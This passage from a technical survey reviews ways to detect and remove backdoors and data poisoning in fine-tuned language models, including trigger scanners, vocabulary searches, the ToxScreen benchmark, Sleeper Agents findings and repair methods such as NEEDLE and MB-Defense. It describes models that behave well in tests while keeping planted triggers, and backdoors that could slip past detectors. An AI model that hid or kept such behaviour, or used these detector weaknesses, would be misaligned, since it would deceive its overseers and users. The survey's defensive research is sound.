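The researchers say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the first two steps. The last two use different settings for fixed responses and for insecure code, and the final check tests whether responses become nearly identical or, for insecure code, whether its rate doubles. A tester could run both versions, but a backdoor that did something else, such as praising a brand in varied language, might pass both.

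A bigger doubt is whether a model would leak a trigger that it had rarely seen, which the study doesn't show. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-response models were poisoned, which gave the models plenty to memorise. Many of the attacks described earlier need 100 poisoned examples or fewer.

Others have tried the scanner on different kinds of poison. In *Localize-and-Detect*, it flagged two of four models with an ordinary trigger and none of 18 models with poison tied to a task. Fragments of the planted text appeared in the outputs of all 18, so the models had memorised the poison, but there was no trigger for the scanner to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short passages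 that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it was not a full run of the scanner, but it suggests that a trigger made of a topic and a mood leaks much less than a fixed phrase.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Testing the search on models with clean counterparts

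*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection for testing searches of this kind. It contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, turn its tone negative, or criticise one person. For each configuration, the collection also includes a clean model tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples, so that testers can see how a detector behaves on a model without a backdoor.

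The defender in this benchmark, published in July 2026, has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data and the base model. This reasonably describes an auditor checking whether anything makes a model drop its refusals.

In the most effective search, which was also the crudest, the team added each of about 24,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts and counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

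This result overstates how well the method would work in a real audit, because the team had put the real trigger on the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. An auditor would not know whether the list contained the trigger or where to insert it. The search also requires generating about 3.6 million responses per model. If the trigger could be any pair of entries from the list, there would be 576 million candidates, so trying them all is realistic only for very short triggers.

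Ranking first doesn't always show that a candidate is the planted trigger either, because many random candidates can also change the model's behaviour. In one Qwen model that sorted requests into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also made it call harmful requests safe. In one Llama model, the typical random candidate made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. With so many effective candidates, the planted trigger can be hard to identify, and in another Qwen model it ranked only 345th.

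Searches that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not anybody has planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. This weakness is a reason not to deploy the model, but the experiments on harmless data showed that tuning without malicious intent can weaken refusals too.

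To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. For a candidate *c*, they calculated

ρ(*c*) = σ(prompt with *c*) / σ(prompt alone)

where σ is the size of that effect. Planted triggers tended to have a low ratio, as if the model were bypassing its refusals altogether, while most jailbreaks had a higher one. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method, so somebody should repeat the test with a limit fixed in advance.

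Related subjects can also set off a trigger based on meaning. One Llama model had learned to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, but mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tries a few examples from each of many categories could therefore find a backdoor without guessing its exact subject.

Comparison with the clean counterparts also revealed a possible warning sign in ordinary benchmarks. Average scores stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean models', much as in *PoisonForge*. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by as much as 10 points. They fell with the backdoors that weaken refusals and rose with those that make the model's tone negative. To see these changes, a buyer would need a clean model to compare with the suspect one.

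Other researchers have tried to work back from the behaviour to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the bad behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes represent. This worked on simple backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger. Like most of the methods here, this requires knowing which behaviour to look for.

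### Choosing a method

A tester who can get the base model should generally compare the suspect model with it, since this requires little more than running a second model. The methods also detect different attacks, so a clean result from one is little evidence against the attacks it doesn't cover.

| Method | Access needed | Attacks covered | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Localize-and-Detect* | Responses and probabilities from the base and tuned models | Planted text tied to a task on the tester's list | Right task for 45 of 53 successful attacks; 1 of 30 clean models flagged | At most 2 of 12 when clean training covered 40 or 100 tasks |
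| *CANARY* | Activations of both models, and a clean tuned model | Harmful advice mixed into training data | Near-perfect separation at 1% contamination; about 2.5% false positives expected | Weaker on SmolLM2 and on small adapters |
| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of both models | Backdoors whose behaviour shows up in particular words | Telling word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings | Lists for clean controls can look equally suspicious |
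| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Files of the suspect model | Fixed trigger phrases, especially with a fixed response | 36 of 41 backdoors; 0 of 13 clean models flagged | 0 of 18 models with poison tied to a task |
| Vocabulary search (Hughes and colleagues) | The suspect model, and knowledge of the feared behaviour | Very short triggers | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, when it was on the list | Jailbreaks cause false hits; longer triggers are impractical to search for |

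## Weakening or removing a planted behaviour

No screening method or test catches every attack, so anyone who uses a stranger's data or model may have to assume that some poison got through. They can choose training settings that make a model slower to learn the poison, try to remove the planted behaviour from a finished model, or limit its effect during use. Most of these measures reduce accuracy somewhat or require knowing something about the attack.

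### Training settings that limit poison

In the James Bond experiments, Wan and colleagues found that the models learned their ordinary tasks sooner than the poisoned examples, so an owner can weaken the planted behaviour by stopping training early. Stopping after two passes through the training data instead of ten cut the attack success rate from 92.8% to 21.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. Keeping all ten passes but cutting the learning rate to a tenth was worse on both measures, with an attack success rate of 29.9% and an 8.0% drop in accuracy. Using a smaller model also helped. With 100 clean-label examples, the version with 770 million weights made the intended error 24.8% of the time, less than half the rate in the main test.

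Stopping training early works only if the poison is harder to learn than the task. In the *BenchDoor* experiments, the models had learned the poison better than the clean data after two passes, so stopping there would not have helped. Stopping early also lowers the model's accuracy, even if the dataset contains no poison.

Another setting determines which text the training measures. Instruction tuning usually counts only the response, as in the formula for *L* given earlier. The software can also count the instruction, made of the pieces *x₁*, *x₂* and so on:

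L_whole = L − [log p(*x₁*) + log p(*x₂* | *x₁*) + …]

Sun and colleagues compared the two in an appendix to *PoisonForge*, using 16 versions of their attack on each of three models. The table gives the mean attack success rates.

| Model | Loss on the response only | Loss on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 37.1% | 4.4% |
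| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% |

On the Qwen model, seven of the 16 versions never succeeded. The researchers attribute this to much of the training now going to predicting ordinary instructions, so that the ten poisoned responses have less influence. The change is easy to make, but the comparison covers only attack success, so its effect on ordinary performance is unknown. It also makes training on private conversations riskier, because Furukawa and Oprea could extract the questions more easily when the model had learned to predict them.

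Tuning all of a model's weights instead of an adapter lowered attack success even more in *PoisonForge*, and the fully tuned models scored higher than the adapters in seven of nine comparisons on general tests. However, Chaudhari and colleagues' results show that full tuning isn't a dependable defence.

### Further training on clean data

An owner who already has a poisoned model might hope that more training would wash the poison out. The best-known evidence against this is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts that their backdoors could survive three standard kinds of safety training:

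- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model trains on examples of good responses.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback:** people's judgements of the model's responses steer its training.
- **Adversarial training:** developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found something similar with clean number lists. If developers never find the real trigger, every example they add trains the model to behave well when the trigger is absent, which ties the planted behaviour more closely to the trigger.

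Xu and colleagues seem to disagree, since they concluded that training on human feedback might reduce backdoors to some degree. But they tested the opposite order, using their instruction triggers to poison both Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and its chat version, which was already trained on human feedback. They also tried adding clean demonstrations to the input, with two correctly answered examples for each possible answer.

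| Model | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2 with demonstrations | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat version | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Chat version with demonstrations | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

The chat version was harder to poison, but this doesn't show that human-feedback training can remove an existing backdoor. The demonstrations gave more protection than the feedback training on two of the three datasets. However, they don't change the model's weights, so the backdoor is still present when the prompt doesn't include demonstrations.

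Xu and colleagues' results agreed with Hubinger's when they poisoned FLAN-T5 models on one of four datasets and then tuned them on each of the other three. The attack success rate stayed between 73.9% and 100%, and the largest drop was about 20 points. An owner can't count on clean training to remove a backdoor, although it gradually did so in Souly and colleagues' experiments when all the poisoned examples came first.

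A newer comparison gives some idea of why. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The backdoors made the model reply with an insult, refuse to help, or insert a secret key into code, each with two kinds of trigger. The team then tried five ways of removing them:

- **Clean tuning** trains the model on ordinary instructions and responses.
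- **Overwriting** does the same but puts the trigger into each instruction.
- **CROW** (2025) adds a penalty to clean tuning that keeps the activations of neighbouring layers similar.
- **BD-VAX** (2026) builds other backdoored versions of the model, uses them to find suspicious components, suppresses these and then tunes the model further.
- **NEEDLE**, the team's own method, edits the weights directly.

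The table shows the mean attack success rate over the six backdoors and the relative change in scores on tests of general ability.

| Method | Gemma 3: attack success | Gemma 3: ability | Qwen3: attack success | Qwen3: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | | 99.1% | |
| Clean tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | 65.4% | +2.0% |
| Overwriting | 29.4% | +0.7% | 29.6% | +1.9% |
| CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | 63.3% | −4.5% |
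| BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | 27.8% | +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.0% | −0.7% |

Some of these averages combine backdoors that were almost entirely removed with others that mostly survived. Overwriting cut the insult and refusal backdoors to 1.0% or less, but the code backdoors still worked 84.0% to 91.5% of the time. The team had put the triggers into general instructions, whereas the code backdoors appeared in requests for code, so the new examples probably seldom contradicted them. Clean training seems to work best when it shows the model the trigger in the situation where the backdoor operates, which ordinary clean data seldom does.

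### Editing out a backdoor with a known trigger

NEEDLE requires the trigger, but not the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model. It first compares the model's average activations with and without the trigger, which gives a direction *b* for the backdoor at each layer. Simply preventing the layers from writing along *b* would remove most of the behaviour. But *b* overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse dangerous requests, and in one test on Gemma this edit raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points.

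NEEDLE therefore also finds four directions associated with refusal. It takes *u*, the part of *b* at right angles to all four, and changes each matrix *W* through which the middle and later layers write their results:

*W′* = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / |*u*|²

Because *b*ᵀ*u* equals |*u*|², the product *b*ᵀ*W′* is zero, so the edited matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction. Because *u* is perpendicular to the refusal directions, the edit doesn't change what the matrix writes along them. The method then corrects for small changes that earlier edits cause in later layers. In the same test, harmful responses rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.0.

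All four code backdoors stopped working. The refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove because their effect looks much like the behaviour that NEEDLE is meant to protect. On Qwen3, they still had success rates of 11.5% and 15.5%.

An owner would first have to find the trigger, perhaps with a scanner like that of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Kim and colleagues assumed a known trigger throughout, so their results don't show how well the edit works with the partial or inexact triggers that scanners often recover.

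### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

MB-Defense is meant for an owner who doesn't know the trigger. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, have the owner plant backdoors of their own, so that the model comes to handle all of its backdoors in a similar way, and then train the model out of that shared response. It works in four steps:

1. The owner chooses four short, rare strings as defensive triggers and pairs each with a fixed sequence of unrelated words.
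2. The owner puts each defensive trigger into 1% of the training examples and replaces their responses with its word sequence. The attacker's poison, if there is any, stays in the data.
3. The owner tunes the model on the whole mixture. It learns the attacker's backdoor and the four defensive ones together.
4. The owner tunes the model again on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, with and without the defensive triggers.

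For an instruction *x* with the correct response *y*, the last step lowers

loss = −log p(*y* | *x*) − λ log σ(p(*y* | *x_d*) / p(*y_d* | *x_d*))

Here *x_d* is the instruction with a defensive trigger, *y_d* is the matching word sequence, and σ is the same function as in the word-counting program. The first term preserves the model's ordinary ability. The second, which λ = 0.1 keeps fairly small, rewards the model for preferring the correct response over the word sequence when the trigger is present. If the attacker's trigger now works through the same internal response, this training should weaken that trigger's effect too.

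Kim and Lee tested the method on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, with 20% poisoned. They used four models and eight attacks, which combined two behaviours (insulting the user and refusing to answer) with four kinds of trigger: a rare string, a fixed sentence, a grammatical form and GPT-4o's writing style. The table averages their attack success rates over the eight attacks.

| Model | No defence | Tuning on 128 clean examples | MB-Defense |
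|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 89% | 72% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 66% | 47% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 51% | 26% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 61% | 47% | 0.5% |

No attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time after MB-Defense. On Llama 2, it also reduced the success rate of a backdoor triggered by an ordinary polite phrase from 83.5% to zero for insults and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals.

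Clean tuning did remove some of the backdoors triggered by writing style. On Llama 2, it reduced the rate of insults from 83.5% to 1.8%. This may be because the backdoor was also activating on ordinary instructions, in which case tuning on clean examples would train directly against it. With the refusal version of the backdoor, Llama 2 answered only 16.5% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 57.8% for a clean model, so that version was probably activating on many of them.

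Some evidence suggests that the backdoors merge. Before the last step, between 30% and 38% of the change that a defensive trigger caused in Llama 2's activations lay along the two main directions of change caused by the attacker's trigger, compared with about 0.1% or less for random directions. But when the attacker's trigger was a rare string, a harmless string caused about as much overlap as a defensive trigger, so part of the effect may be a general reaction to odd text. The evidence is stronger for triggers based on grammar or writing style, where defensive triggers caused more overlap than harmless rewording did.

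The method is also sensitive to its settings. With six defensive triggers instead of four, the rare-string attack on the smaller Qwen3 model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% without any defence. Kim and Lee think the model had learned to respond strangely to anything strange in the input. Replacing the unrelated words with ordinary sentences also failed, leaving attack success as high as 80.3% and lowering accuracy.

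Accuracy falls even with the best settings. The larger Qwen3 model answered 90.4% of test instructions correctly after clean training, but between 76.6% and 88.9% after poisoning and MB-Defense. The attacks were also much larger and more obvious than most of those described earlier, with over 10,000 poisoned examples and behaviours that any user would notice. The tests don't show whether the method would remove a slight bias planted with 50 examples, and it has no obvious way to affect poison without a trigger.

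MB-Defense requires control of the original training run, so it can't repair a downloaded model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that works on finished models. The model's owner plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly to that trigger. The main tests targeted backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The poisoned training data contained 200 malicious examples and 20,000 clean ones, a more realistic proportion than 20%. The method substantially reduced attack success on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

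This method depends on different backdoors with the same purpose having similar effects inside a model. Iwahana and colleagues found similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers for triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some triggers of different kinds. The backdoor the owner plants must have the same purpose as the attacker's, so the owner has to guess what the attacker wanted.

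### Limiting the behaviour in use

Some measures work while the model is in use, without changing its weights. Before the model reads the user's text, a filter can delete words that make the text less predictable. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama 2, such a filter cut the success rate of the rare-string trigger from 83.5% to 29.4% for insults, but that of the grammatical trigger only from 96.3% to 86.6%. Against Xu and colleagues' strongest instruction trigger, it lowered the success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. Removing part of a trigger may not be enough, since some of their backdoors still worked when only a tenth of the triggering instruction was left. For custom assistants, instructions meant to neutralise the planted behaviour were just as unreliable.

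If the owner also has the base model, they can intervene in the tuned model's activations. Parekh extended *CANARY*, the method for detecting harmful training data, to do this. The owner finds the features whose activity changed most between the base model and the tuned one, and sets them to zero at one layer whenever the tuned model runs. In a Qwen model with 500 million weights, tuned on medical data that was 5% harmful, suppressing 16 features cut the rate of harmful responses from 70% to 10%. The model's perplexity didn't change, so it still wrote fluently.

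This result is promising, but it comes from a single small model, and 10% is still a lot of harmful medical advice. Fluency is also a weak test of what the model lost, because a fluent model can still be wrong about medicine. The features that changed most could include useful things it learned from the 95% of the data that was sound. The weights still contain the behaviour, so anyone who copies the model without the added step gets the harmful version.

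### Choosing between repair and retraining

The table lists what each method requires. None requires identifying the poisoned examples, but several need information that the owner of a suspect model often won't have.

| Method | What the owner must know about the attack | What the owner must have |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer passes, lower learning rate or loss on the whole text | Nothing | Control of the training |
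| Clean tuning | Nothing | The model's weights and clean examples |
| Overwriting | The trigger, and the tasks where it works | The weights and clean examples of those tasks |
| NEEDLE | The trigger | The weights |
| MB-Defense | That it uses a trigger | Control of the training and 128 checked examples |
| Dummy backdoor | Its purpose | The weights, and examples of the bad and good behaviour |
| Feature suppression | The subject affected | The weights of the tuned model and a trusted base model |
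| Retraining | Nothing | A trusted base model and checked data |

If the suspect item is an adapter that hasn't been merged into the base model, the simplest remedy is to stop loading it, because the base model's weights are unchanged. Otherwise, retraining is usually a better choice than repair for an owner who has a trusted base model and can replace the suspect data. Retraining also works against poison tied to a task or topic, which trigger-based methods don't address. In *PoisonForge*, training an adapter on about 1,000 examples took roughly half an hour on one GPU, which is probably less time than a careful repair would take.

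Checking the data matters more than retraining. Wan and colleagues filtered out half of the poisoned examples and retrained, but their attack still worked about a third of the time. An owner who can't check a dataset thoroughly would do better to replace it than to filter it.

Repair makes more sense when the model's author has kept the training data private, or when the tuning was too expensive to repeat. NEEDLE is then the strongest option if the owner knows the trigger. But removing one backdoor doesn't rule out a second that nobody has found, so an owner who repairs a stranger's model still has to decide how far to trust the rest of it. Retraining also can't be relied on to remove a backdoor from the base model, as Zhang's pretraining experiments show, so the base model should come directly from a developer the owner trusts.
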